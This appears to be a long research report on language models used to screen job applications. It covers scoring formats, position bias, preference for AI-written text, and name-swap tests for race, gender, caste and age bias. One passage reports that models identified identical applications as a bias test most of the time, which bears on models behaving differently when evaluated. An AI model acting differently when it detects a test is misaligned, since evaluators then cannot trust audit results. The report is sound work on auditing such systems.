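| Form | Example | For it | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | "Shortlist" | Easy to act on | Hides how close the decision was |
| Grade | "Good match" | Easy to read, with no false precision | Many applicants tie |
| Number | 72 out of 100 | Can show small differences | The same number means different things from different models |
| Checklist | "Payroll software: missing" | A person can check each item against the résumé | Someone has to decide how much each item counts |
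| Choice between two | "Candidate B" | Needs no scale | Requires many comparisons, and order can affect the answer |
| Full ranking | B, D, A, C | Produces a shortlist directly | Long prompts, and order can affect the answer |

Greenhouse uses four grades, from "Strong match" to "Limited match", and a fifth category for applicants who need manual review. Hireology's *AI Match* marks each attribute on a checklist as found, missing or unclear, and sorts applicants by the number matched. This count gives a minor attribute the same weight as an essential one.

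Having a language model compare every pair among 1,000 applicants would take 499,500 comparisons. Sorting them would take about 10,000, but it works only if the model's choices are consistent. As Castleman and colleagues point out, if a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, there is no top candidate.

### How well each form detects missing qualifications

Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested all six forms in *Can AI Judge You?* They chose 14 jobs in India, in fields such as software, law and medicine, and had a language model write a résumé for each that documented only the required qualifications. They then made 14 variants of each résumé by removing evidence of one to three required qualifications or adding one to three preferred ones. Including the originals, there were 210 résumés. When experts compared a sample of the variants with the originals, about 80% of their judgements agreed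 with the intended order.

Four recent open-weight models judged each résumé 20 times. The table shows the number of jobs, out of 14, in which the average judgement fell when the researchers removed one required qualification and when they removed three.

| Model | Yes or no | Grade from 1 to 5 | Number from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1, then 5 | 9, then 10 | 12, then 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7, then 12 | 13, then 14 | 11, then 14 |
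| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0, then 2 | 6, then 10 | 11, then 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10, then 11 | 11, then 13 | 14, then 14 |

Yes-or-no answers often didn't reflect large differences. Removing three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time.

The measure somewhat favours numerical scores, because it counts any fall in the average, however small. A model that ignored the missing qualification but gave slightly varying scores would seem to detect it in about half of the jobs. The results for three missing qualifications are too consistent to be explained by such variation.

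Scores from different models are hard to compare. Roy and colleagues looked for the cutoff that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers, and found 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. A score of 60 would therefore mean "yes" from two models and "no" from the others. An employer that changes models but keeps its cutoff may change who passes.

The models also weighted the same qualification differently. Removing evidence of database skills from the software engineer's résumé lowered its score by an estimated 20 points with GPT-OSS-120B but only 4 with Nemotron-3-Ultra. Removing evidence of automated testing raised the score from DeepSeek-V4-Pro by about 2 points.

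With the checklist, all four models reliably detected added qualifications. They were much less reliable at detecting missing ones, with rates ranging from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A lenient model may accept a skill that a résumé implies but no longer documents. Applicants who have the skill then compete for interviews with people who only appear to have it.

Roy and colleagues found that names had little or no effect on the scores. Résumés with surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes, historically disadvantaged groups with constitutional protection, did not score significantly differently from those with other Indian surnames. In a parallel test of names associated with five racial and ethnic groups, three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron-3-Ultra showed 29. For example, it gave the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé a median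 score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

### Order effects

Castleman and colleagues asked language models to choose between two résumés, one of which had extra relevant qualifications. With one extra qualification, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better résumé in 87% to 93% of pairs, depending on which model had written the résumés, and GPT-4o mini did so in 50% to 59%. With three, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better résumé in 99% of pairs and GPT-4o mini in 86% to 97%.

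The models could also decline to choose. When the typical model made an error, it declined to choose 93% of the time and chose the weaker candidate 7% of the time. An employer that allows a "no preference" answer can send those pairs to a person instead of requiring a choice from the model.

Castleman and colleagues randomised the order of the résumés, which evens out any effect of position. Roy and colleagues measured that effect directly and found that all four of their models chose the stronger résumé more often when it came second, by 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These two models chose it less than half the time when it came first. In lists of four, the strongest résumé was most likely to be chosen when it was listed last, and its chances fell the closer it was to the top.

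The favoured position varies. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), five other current models ranked four applicants, with ties allowed, and the applicant listed first gained an average of 0.11 places. Outside hiring, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed older models' choices between two descriptions of a product, research paper or film. The first description won between 11% and 92% of the time, depending on the model and the texts.

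The order in which applicants are presented can put a group at a disadvantage even if the model never sees a name. Suppose a model picks the second of two equally qualified applicants 60% of the time. Suppose also that the system sorts applicants by surname before removing the names, which puts the group B applicant first in 70% of pairs with one applicant from each group. Group B then wins 0.7 × 40% + 0.3 × 60% = 46% of these comparisons and group A wins 54%, an impact ratio of 0.85. A name-swap test that shuffles the order would not detect this disadvantage.

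### Poor judgement that looks fair

A screener can also treat all names alike because it judges all applicants poorly. Webster tested this on 13 model versions from eight AI platforms, all free to use in 2025. He wrote résumés for a finance director, a personnel manager and a fraud-prevention executive, removed the names, and had the models rate each résumé for all three jobs.

For the personnel job, the faster version of ChatGPT gave the personnel résumé 83, the fraud résumé 61 and the finance résumé 24. The faster version of Grok gave them 92, 92 and 89. Grok's scores hardly depended on whether the experience suited the job, but they differed when each résumé was paired with its own job, so it could detect some differences in quality.

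Webster then submitted two résumés from a service worker for the finance job. One was well written but irrelevant. The other was full of misplaced financial keywords, and mentioned, for example, overhearing conversations about working capital. The keywords determined almost all of the variation in Grok's ratings. ChatGPT gave both résumés very low scores and described the second as a "clever and humorous attempt" at satire.

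A model may show little bias because it isn't making a meaningful judgement, which Webster calls the "Illusion of Neutrality". Such a model disadvantages qualified applicants who don't repeat the advertisement's terms, such as the veterans whose skills keyword filters miss. The test used only a few invented résumés, and the models are now more than a year old, so the results are weak evidence about current products. They do show that a small gap in a name-swap test is reassuring only if the screener can also recognise a good applicant.

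### Summaries passed to a second model

Some employers use a language model to summarise each application for a recruiter or a second model. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the first model sees the applicant's name. They paired 1,073 synthetic résumés with real job advertisements and gave each résumé eight names in turn, one for each combination of gender and race or ethnicity (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white). Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemma, wrote 982,656 summaries. The models were asked to report facts in three sentences of each summary and assess the applicant's fit for the job in a fourth.

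Almost none of the summaries mentioned the applicant's name, and none used a gendered pronoun. The facts stayed largely the same across names, but the wording of the fourth sentence sometimes changed. For a chief executive's job, Llama's summary listed "the ability to direct staff" when the applicant had an Asian woman's name, and "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" when the same applicant had a Black man's name. Removing names before the second model reads the summary would not remove such a difference.

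Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score applicants' fit from 1 to 10 based on the original résumé, the fourth sentence alone or the full summary. For each résumé, they compared all 28 pairs of its eight versions and counted how often one version reached a cutoff of 6 and the other didn't. For example, if six versions pass and two fail, 12 of the 28 pairs disagree, or 43%. The table shows the average percentage of pairs that disagree for summaries written by Gemma.

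| Scoring model | Original résumé | Fourth sentence only | Full summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 5.6% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | 2.9% | 10.2% | 4.4% |

Passing on only the assessment made decisions much less stable. Compared with using the résumé, passing on the full summary made decisions less stable with one scoring model and more stable with the other, so summarising doesn't necessarily reduce stability.

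When the models scored the original résumés, some name groups consistently did better than others. With the fourth sentence alone, this pattern largely disappeared. Changes went in both directions, so comparing selection rates would not reveal them.

Applicants close to the cutoff could be harmed most. Large changes in wording were also more common for résumés that listed many jobs, which may include those of people with interrupted careers. They were less common for applicants who closely matched the job. In 72% to 88% of the cases where the wording changed greatly with a different name, it also changed greatly when the same name was run again, so the name was often not the main cause.

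### A preference for model-written text

Writing a résumé with AI may help an applicant if a similar model does the screening. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested this on 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools were common. Language models rewrote only the opening summary of each résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

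After adjusting for measurable features of the writing, Xu and colleagues found a self-preference of 67% to 82% among the larger models. This figure is the difference between two probabilities, so a model at 82% chooses its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9%. The models also favoured their own summaries when human judges thought the human one was better written.

In a simulation, five people each had two versions of their résumé, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the screening model. These ten résumés competed for four interviews. Across 24 occupations, the versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

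The name "self-preference" is partly misleading, because models seem to favor model-written text in general. In a direct comparison, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Żatuchin estimated that models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than their general preferences would predict, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. In the same data, every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones at least 77% of the time.

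Even if all applicants use AI, their choice of tool somewhat affects their scores. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, had 11 models write cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, then had nine of those models score the letters. Letters by two small models that run on an applicant's own computer scored lowest. The differences shrank when the scoring models were also given the résumé, with the most favoured writing model's advantage falling from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale.

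In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates used one of the small models and the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. This pushed about 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top half, in addition to the roughly two who dropped out because of ordinary score variation.

Pagan and colleagues argue that this preference harms people who can't pay for better tools. That is plausible but probably overstated, since applicants can use free versions of the major chatbots, like those Webster tested. People who write their applications without AI are probably harmed more. If older applicants, for example, use AI less, the preference could have a disparate impact on them, but none of these studies measured who uses which tool.

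Xu and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's self-preference from 82% to 61% by telling it to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote reduced it to 30%, but adding two voters that choose at random would already reduce it to 41%. The vote may therefore have reduced self-preference partly by making the system worse at telling résumés apart.

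### Testing whether the answers are stable

The simplest way to check whether a model's answers are consistent is to send the same prompt several times. An applicant who passes in seven of ten runs has a 42% chance of getting different answers in two runs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). In Webster's test, the standard deviation of the slower Gemini model's scores for one résumé was 29.5% of the average. If the average were 75, scores would commonly range from 53 to 97.

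Employers should run this check even if they have set the model to choose the most likely wording every time, because the output can still vary. The check finds most of the fragile cases in Nghiem and colleagues' data without using information about race or gender. But it can't detect a mistake the model makes consistently. The faster Grok model gave almost identical scores each time it rated the same résumé, but those scores could still be wrong, so employers also need test résumés whose correct ranking they already know.

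When a model chooses between two résumés, the employer should run the pair in both orders and record "no preference" if the answer changes. This may happen often, since position decided 40% of the choices in the typical run that Żatuchin examined. For longer lists, the employer can have the model rank the applicants in several shuffled orders and average the ranks. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as an effective way to reduce position bias without changing the model, though each extra order requires another call to the model.

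Rewording the instructions tests whether the result depends on how the prompt happened to be phrased. Vohra and Ravikiran found that rewording had no measurable effect on the gap between Black and white applicants. The gap appeared to change by 0.32 in the raw data, but the difference fell to 0.01 when they compared the same applications. The test should therefore use identical résumés with each version of the prompt.

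The test should also change the order of the criteria. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that reordering changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases, even for the least biased model. That study ranked chatbot answers and text summaries, so the rate for résumés may differ. Individual scores can change even when the average does not, so the employer should count how many applicants move across the cutoff.

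Finally, the employer can compare the stated reasons with the résumé and the decision. Castleman and colleagues found models that described two candidates as equally qualified and then gave "better formatting" as the reason for choosing one, although the formatting was similar. A reason can also be true without having affected the decision. If the stated reason for rejecting the payroll clerk is a lack of reconciliation experience, the employer can add that experience to a copy of the résumé and run the copy several times. If the model still rejects the clerk, the explanation is incomplete or wrong.

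## What tests with swapped names have found in language models

Gao and colleagues ran a name-swap test on 14 language models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The oldest model favoured white names, as US employers do on average, while the newer ones showed no gap or favoured Black names. Other researchers have found gaps in both directions, sometimes with the same model, so the direction depends on more than a model's age.

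### Fourteen models and one question

Gao and colleagues started with 6,006 real entry-level postings, sampled to match the large US companies in the 2022 field experiment. For each posting, they wrote four pairs of profiles, with the two profiles in each pair identical except for the name, which gave 24,024 pairs per model. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

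| Model | Names favoured | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | White | 2.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-5.4-mini | Neither | Not significant |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Black | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Black | 0.61 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Black | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Black | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen3.5-397B | Black | 1.04 each |
| GLM-5.1 | Black | 1.60 |
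| Llama 3.1 8B | Black | 3.01 |

The 2.12-point gap for GPT-3.5-turbo nearly matches the headline gap among human employers. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast are weak evidence, because a test of 14 models could easily produce gaps like theirs by chance.

For gender, the researchers tested 13 models on 48,048 pairs each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points. Of the twelve newer models, ten favoured women, by 0.18 points (Gemma 4 31B) to 5.80 points (Claude 3 Haiku), and two showed no gap.

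These averages understate how often a name changed the answer. Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. About 2,180 of those decisions favoured the Black name and about 1,460 favoured the white name. The 3.01 points are the difference between these two counts as a share of all pairs.

The profiles were short, and the prompt included the company, job title, location and posting date but no job description. A real screener would usually have more information. All the jobs were entry-level, every model received the same prompt, and the researchers switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 models. The test also included only one model from 2023, so the evidence for a reversal between generations depends on GPT-3.5-turbo's results in this one test.

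### The same old model in other tests

Two other groups tested GPT-3.5 on different material and got different results. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An, Huang and colleagues had the model score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew each applicant's work experience, education and skills at random from realistic distributions, then assigned a name at random.

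Black women scored 0.38 points higher than similar white men, white women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. When An and colleagues compared all Black applicants with all white applicants, the gap was only 0.07 points, because Black women's advantage nearly cancelled out Black men's disadvantage. A test that reports race and gender separately can miss such a pattern. Gao and colleagues report one racial gap for men and women together, so their figures could also hide different gaps for men and women.

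GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so even an average loss of 0.30 on a 100-point scale could mean that 6% of résumés dropped by five points, some of them below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than similar white men. Black women were 1.7 points more likely to pass, and white women 1.4 points.

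The researchers later extended the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Their VoxDev summary, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), reports that all five models scored women higher and most scored Black men lower. It also describes both patterns as consistent across all five models, which is a stronger claim about Black men than "most".

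In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used the real application files of 801 people who applied for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. The files included résumés and transcripts of recorded interviews. The researchers made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of two genders and four racial or ethnic groups, by changing names, pronouns and other direct signals of gender, race or ethnicity. The models summarised each applicant's qualifications and then gave a hiring recommendation from 1 to 5.

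All eight models in this 2024 version rated women somewhat higher than men, and they generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than white ones. According to Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models*, a later version covering 11 models found differences in the same direction, often of just a few percentage points. With GPT-3.5, the pattern persisted when the researchers reworded the prompt, removed the interviews, told the model to follow anti-discrimination rules, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia.

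| Test of GPT-3.5 | Material | Answer | Result by race | Result by gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Short profiles, entry-level jobs | Yes or no | Favours white names | Favours men |
| An and colleagues | Invented résumés, entry-level jobs | 0 to 100 | Lower for Black men, highest for Black women | Favours women |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Real teaching applications | 1 to 5 | Favours Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants | Favours women |

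*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé tests of the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation. OpenAI released several versions of GPT-3.5, which might account for part of the disagreement among tests, but not the difference between these two.

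Gao and colleagues found that the gap reversed between GPT-3.5-turbo and newer models in their test. Their results don't establish that models from 2023 generally favoured white men, because the best-known of those models did the opposite with other applications.

### Choosing between a man and a woman

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) had 22 models choose between two candidates, whereas the tests above had the model judge one application at a time. Language models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations. Each prompt contained a job description and two CVs for that occupation, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. Rozado then swapped the names and asked again.

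In Rozado's test of 22 models, the models chose the woman in 56.9% of about 30,700 decisions and the man in 43.1%. Treated as selection rates, these give men an impact ratio of 0.76, which fails the four-fifths rule. All 22 models significantly favoured women. Women were chosen more often in every occupation, though for carpenters the difference could be chance, and the preference was stronger in occupations where more women work. The share of decisions favouring the woman rose to 58.9% when the CVs also stated the applicant's gender. The preference disappeared when Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and alternated which label stood for the woman.

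This agrees with *JobFair* (Wang and Wu, 2024), an earlier test that found seven of ten models biased against men in at least one industry, with the strongest bias in healthcare.

Rozado also had the models rate each CV separately from 1 to 10. Women scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher on average, and no single model showed a significant difference. If the scores followed a bell curve, this would put the woman ahead in about 53% of pairs, compared with 56.9% when the models chose between two candidates directly. Comparing candidates may have produced a preference that was absent when the models rated each CV separately. The ten-point scale may also have been too coarse to show a preference, because a model that slightly prefers one of two good candidates can still give both an 8.

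The order of the CVs had about twice the effect of gender. The models chose the first CV 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models favoured that position. Each CV appeared once under each gender in the same position, so order can't explain the preference for women. Tests that don't balance position in this way can mislead badly. *Beyond the Name* (2026) reports 41,717 comparisons by nine open models. Forcing the models to choose produced an apparent impact ratio of 0.39, which came from the position of the résumés and the format of the question, not from genuine bias.

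Whether a model is asked for a score or a ranking can also change which group appears to benefit. In *FAIRE*, Wen, Patil and colleagues (2025) had several models score and rank résumés, and found that the size and direction of racial bias varied with the model and the method.

### Company details and selective hiring

Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most of the gap between groups. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this still worked when the prompt was more like one an employer might write. They put names associated with Black and white men and women on 111 real IT résumés and tried four instructions against discrimination, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

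With simple prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and white applicants was under 2 percentage points in all four open models. The researchers then added Meta's name, a location and text about the company's culture from its careers page to the prompts. After this change, Mistral Small 24B selected Black applicants for interviews 11 points more often than white applicants with the same résumés, up from about 2.

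GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they could answer only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models wrote out their reasoning first, then returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For the selective test, Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The largest gaps averaged 12 points across the four instructions and reached 15 points with a single instruction.

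Every gap favoured Black applicants over white ones or women over men, although the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but they were about as large after that language was removed. Descriptions of General Motors and Palantir also produced gaps. Changing the model's internal representation of race and gender largely removed the gaps, but none of the four instructions did so reliably. Most of the prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, which might have given the models more relevant information.

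Two tests of newer models found much less bias. *Minimal But Conditional* (2026) first confirmed that three current models could tell stronger candidates from weaker ones. It then tested conditions meant to provoke bias: weaker candidates, casually phrased prompts and added language about cultural fit. Racial and gender bias remained very small, although the one open-weight model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

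Vohra and Ravikiran gave five models 12 hiring profiles under 40 names. Shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. When the models rated applicants from 1 to 5, Black names scored 0.047 points higher, which was not significant after correction for the 36 planned comparisons. The researchers also planted artificial disparities in the data to test their method. It reliably detected the larger ones but could have missed effects as small as those in dispute.

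Newer models may therefore be less sensitive to names. These two tests don't establish this, because they used different résumés and prompts from those of Karvonen and Marks, and Vohra and Ravikiran's prompts contained little context. An employer could test the new models with its own company description and selection instructions.

### Other reasons the results disagree

How selective a job is affects the size of a gap, even if the model's preference stays the same. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and group B's average is 0.1 standard deviations below group A's. If half of group A passes, 46% of group B does, a gap of 4 points and an impact ratio of 0.92. If only 10% of group A passes, 8.4% of group B does. The gap shrinks to 1.6 points, but the ratio also falls, to 0.84. Two studies of the same model can therefore lead to different conclusions about whether its bias is large because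 one uses a stricter cutoff or reports points instead of ratios.

Besides race and gender, a name can suggest social class, and some names are more common than others. In Wilson and Caliskan's test of embedding models, choosing equally common names reversed the racial result. The number of names also matters. Vohra and Ravikiran used five names for each combination of race and gender, so one unusual name made up a fifth of its group, while other researchers used hundreds of names.

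Small tests also produce noisy results. With 24,024 pairs, the margin of error around GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12-point gap was about 0.3 points. With 200 pairs and the same share of differing answers, it would be about 3.3 points, which is larger than any racial gap that Gao and colleagues found. A company that tests 200 pairs could easily get the direction of a gap wrong. If it also tests ten groups in ten jobs, it should expect about five "significant" results by chance at the usual 5% threshold.

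Some tests compare named résumés with a nameless copy, which can confuse the effect of race with the effect of having any name. In one of Webster's tests, the faster Gemini model scored a weak application lower with Black, Hispanic and white names than with no name. The faster Claude model scored two stronger applications higher with names from all three groups than with no name. Someone who compared only the Black names with the nameless copy would have reported a racial penalty in the first case and a racial advantage in the second.

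A model may also recognise that it is being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for the names and then asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. This fell to 2% when the applications varied in quality. The models tied all the identical applications, but they also did so when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a racial preference. But because the models tie such applications, a test that uses them may reveal nothing about how a model ranks real applicants.

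### Whether later training caused the reversal

After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and avoid objectionable answers. This stage is called post-training. Gao and colleagues suggest that models learned to favour white applicants from the text they were first trained on, and that changes in post-training reversed this preference and later moved the models towards neutrality. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, also suspect that attempts to correct bias in post-training produced the preferences they found.

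This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it. GPT-3.5-turbo also went through post-training, so the explanation holds only if developers changed their post-training methods after 2023. Newer models also differ in size and initial training text, and either difference could have contributed.

The most direct test so far is *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), which compared ten open models before and after post-training. The researchers used data from real postings and career profiles to generate job vacancies and pairs of applicants for 76 occupations. Each model chose one applicant from each pair. The researchers varied one applicant's race, gender and age, left the other unchanged, and repeated every choice 20 times, listing each applicant first in half of the runs.

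On average, post-training raised the callback rates of Black applicants and women by between 1.1 and 1.5 points. Nearly all of the racial shift came from Gemma 3 and Granite 4, whose gaps of 7.1 and 6.5 points against Black applicants almost disappeared after post-training. The gender shift fell to 0.5 points when the researchers left out one extreme model, Nemotron Nano 3, but remained significant.

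Post-training can therefore remove a preference for white applicants, as it apparently did in Gemma 3 and Granite 4, but it did not do so consistently across the ten models. These results only weakly support the idea that post-training explains the reversal across the industry.

Researchers could get better evidence by running Gao and colleagues' prompts on several models from 2023 and on saved copies of newer models from each stage of training. The strongest test would be to post-train two copies of the same model, leaving the examples about prejudice out of one, and compare the gap in each. Most developers don't release the data needed for this, but researchers could do it with fully open models.

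### Age

Bone and colleagues also provide the best evidence on age. They signalled age through the year of college graduation, which implied that applicants were either 22 to 35 or 45 to 58. After post-training, all ten models favoured younger applicants, by 1.2 to 12.7 points. Post-training lowered older applicants' callback rate by 3.6 points on average and shifted results against them in eight of the ten models. Granite 4 had no age gap before post-training and a 10-point gap after it. In the 2022 field experiment, applicants over 40 were at a disadvantage of only 0.6 points.

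The two figures are not directly comparable, because the models had to choose between two people, while employers could contact as many as they liked. The résumés differed only in graduation year, so an older applicant had the same work history as a younger one and may have seemed to have achieved less since college. Employers might judge real résumés differently, since older applicants usually list more experience. *Minimal But Conditional* found a preference for candidates who appeared more experienced, and attributed most of it to how the résumés were built rather than to age.

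The age result is more serious because the models tend to agree with one another. Bone and colleagues found that, after post-training, 20.1% of older applicants were chosen less than half the time by at least nine of the ten models, compared with 14.5% of younger applicants. An older applicant rejected by one employer's model would therefore be more likely to be rejected elsewhere, even by a model from another company. Much of the agreement had a better cause, though, because post-training also made the models give more weight to how well applicants' skills and job titles matched the vacancy.

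### Disability and pregnancy

Disability is harder to test because names don't signal it, and adding a disclosure or award to the résumé may change how qualified the applicant appears. Karvonen and Marks cite Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) as evidence of bias against candidates with disabilities, but they didn't test disability themselves, and the other large name-swap tests described here didn't cover it either. Pregnancy is hard to test for the same reasons, and one of the two tests of the same GPT-3.5 version found pregnancy discrimination. A screener that treats names equally may therefore still penalise applicants who mention a disability or pregnancy.

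### Tests outside the United States

Most tests use American names and jobs, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's *Who Gets the Callback?* used 332,044 real job advertisements from an Indian government portal to test six open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to choose between an equally qualified man and woman. The Register (2025) reports that they tended to favour men, whereas Rozado found that 22 models tended to favour women. Both tests required a choice between two people, so that format alone can't explain the difference, but the models, the country or the advertisements could.

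For caste, Roy and colleagues found no significant overall difference between surnames, but some individual scores differed greatly. GPT-OSS-120B gave a complete IT résumé 85 under both "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy". Without two required qualifications, the résumé scored 55 under "Nadar", a surname from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes list, and 78 under "Duraisamy". DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave a surgeon's résumé 30 under "Rahul Damor", whose surname is also from that list, and 70 under "Rahul Tiwari".

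Roy and colleagues picked these cases after seeing the results and found others that went the opposite way, so the cases are not evidence of caste bias. They do show that a name can lower an individual's score by 40 points without producing a difference between groups.

In a Singapore study by Tan and colleagues, the résumés had no names, but the languages and activities listed on them still gave Chinese men an advantage. An employer that recruits in several countries would need a separate test for each, with names and other signals that people there recognise.

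### From a model to a commercial product

These researchers tested general-purpose models with their own prompts. A commercial product may use the same model with a different input, prompt or scoring method, and Karvonen and Marks's results show that changes much smaller than these can create or remove a gap. A result for GPT-4o therefore can't establish whether a product built on GPT-4o discriminates.

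If a product removes names before the model reads the résumé, as Lever's does, a name-swap test will show no gap and will not measure the effect of the proxies that remain in the text.

A model's general record on fairness doesn't help much in predicting how biased it will be in recruitment. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) rated eight models from 0 to 1 on 12 tasks, with higher scores for less bias. GPT-4.1 scored 0.68 in recruitment but only 0.10 on a mental-health task, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.47 in recruitment and 0.78 on a legal task.

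Even a name-swap test of the actual product doesn't show which groups it will select in practice, because real applicants differ in more than their names. GPT-3.5 favoured Black and Hispanic names in Gaebler and colleagues' test. When it rated the 801 original teaching applications, it gave the top score of 5 to a larger share of Black and Hispanic applicants than of white ones. With a cutoff of 4, white applicants passed more often. The sample was too small to tell whether either difference was real, and an employer with a few hundred applicants would have the same problem.

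## From scores to a shortlist and a recruiter's decision

The payroll clerk's application now has a score, and the employer has to decide which applications a recruiter will read. It can set a minimum score, take a fixed number of the highest-scoring applicants, or show recruiters the whole list in order of score.

### Cut-offs and sorted lists

With a fixed cut-off of 70, the clerk passes by scoring 70, whoever else applies. If the employer takes the top 100 instead, the same score may be high enough for one vacancy and too low for the next, depending on the other applicants. A sorted list has no formal cut-off, but in practice applicants are excluded if they rank below the point where the recruiter stops reading.

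*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications scored by pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games rather than résumés. Its models give each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the standard cut-off is 0.5. Some clients see red, yellow and green marks instead, and others see five tiers. On average, 41.8% of applications fell below the cut-off. Employers were unlikely to consider these further, since there were about 2,400 applications per position.

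Coarse scores add an element of luck. Suppose 80 applicants score above 85, another 60 score exactly 85, and the shortlist has 100 places. The last 20 places then depend on whatever the software sorts by next, which might be the application date or the surname.

Position in a sorted list matters even when nobody sets a cut-off. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports that when an online marketplace for hiring professionals randomised the order of its search results, customers' contacts fell sharply over the first few positions and then levelled off. The effect of position was much smaller than the company had estimated from its ordinary records, probably because stronger professionals usually appear nearer the top. Recruiters may read further than these customers did.

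*The Initial Screening Order Problem* (2023) models a reviewer who has no prejudice but gets tired. The reviewer evaluates similar candidates differently depending on where they appear in the list, and doesn't evaluate anyone below the point where the reviewer stops. But a low rank doesn't always lead to rejection. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research on smaller applicant pools, in which employers shortlisted 18% to 31% of applicants ranked in the bottom half.

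Whether a ranking treats groups equally also depends on how far down the list a recruiter reads. *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation in Ranked Lists* (2019) examined 412 lists from a résumé search engine and found that more of them could count as fair to both genders if the user read further. If the user reads everything, any order is fair by this measure. An employer should therefore compare selection rates at the depth its recruiters reach.

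### How selectivity magnifies a small difference

In the earlier example, two groups' average scores were 0.1 standard deviations apart, and a stricter cut-off lowered the impact ratio. Suppose the gap is 0.2 instead, again with normal curves of equal spread and group B behind. The curves overlap so much that a randomly chosen member of B outscores a randomly chosen member of A 44% of the time.

If half of group A passes, the cut-off is at A's average and 0.2 standard deviations above B's, so 42.1% of B passes. If only 10% of A passes, the cut-off is 1.28 standard deviations above A's average and 1.48 above B's, and 6.9% of B passes.

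| Group A's pass rate | Group B's pass rate | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73.9% | 6.1 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 42.1% | 7.9 | 0.84 |
| 25% | 19.1% | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 10% | 6.9% | 3.1 | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4 | 0.58 |

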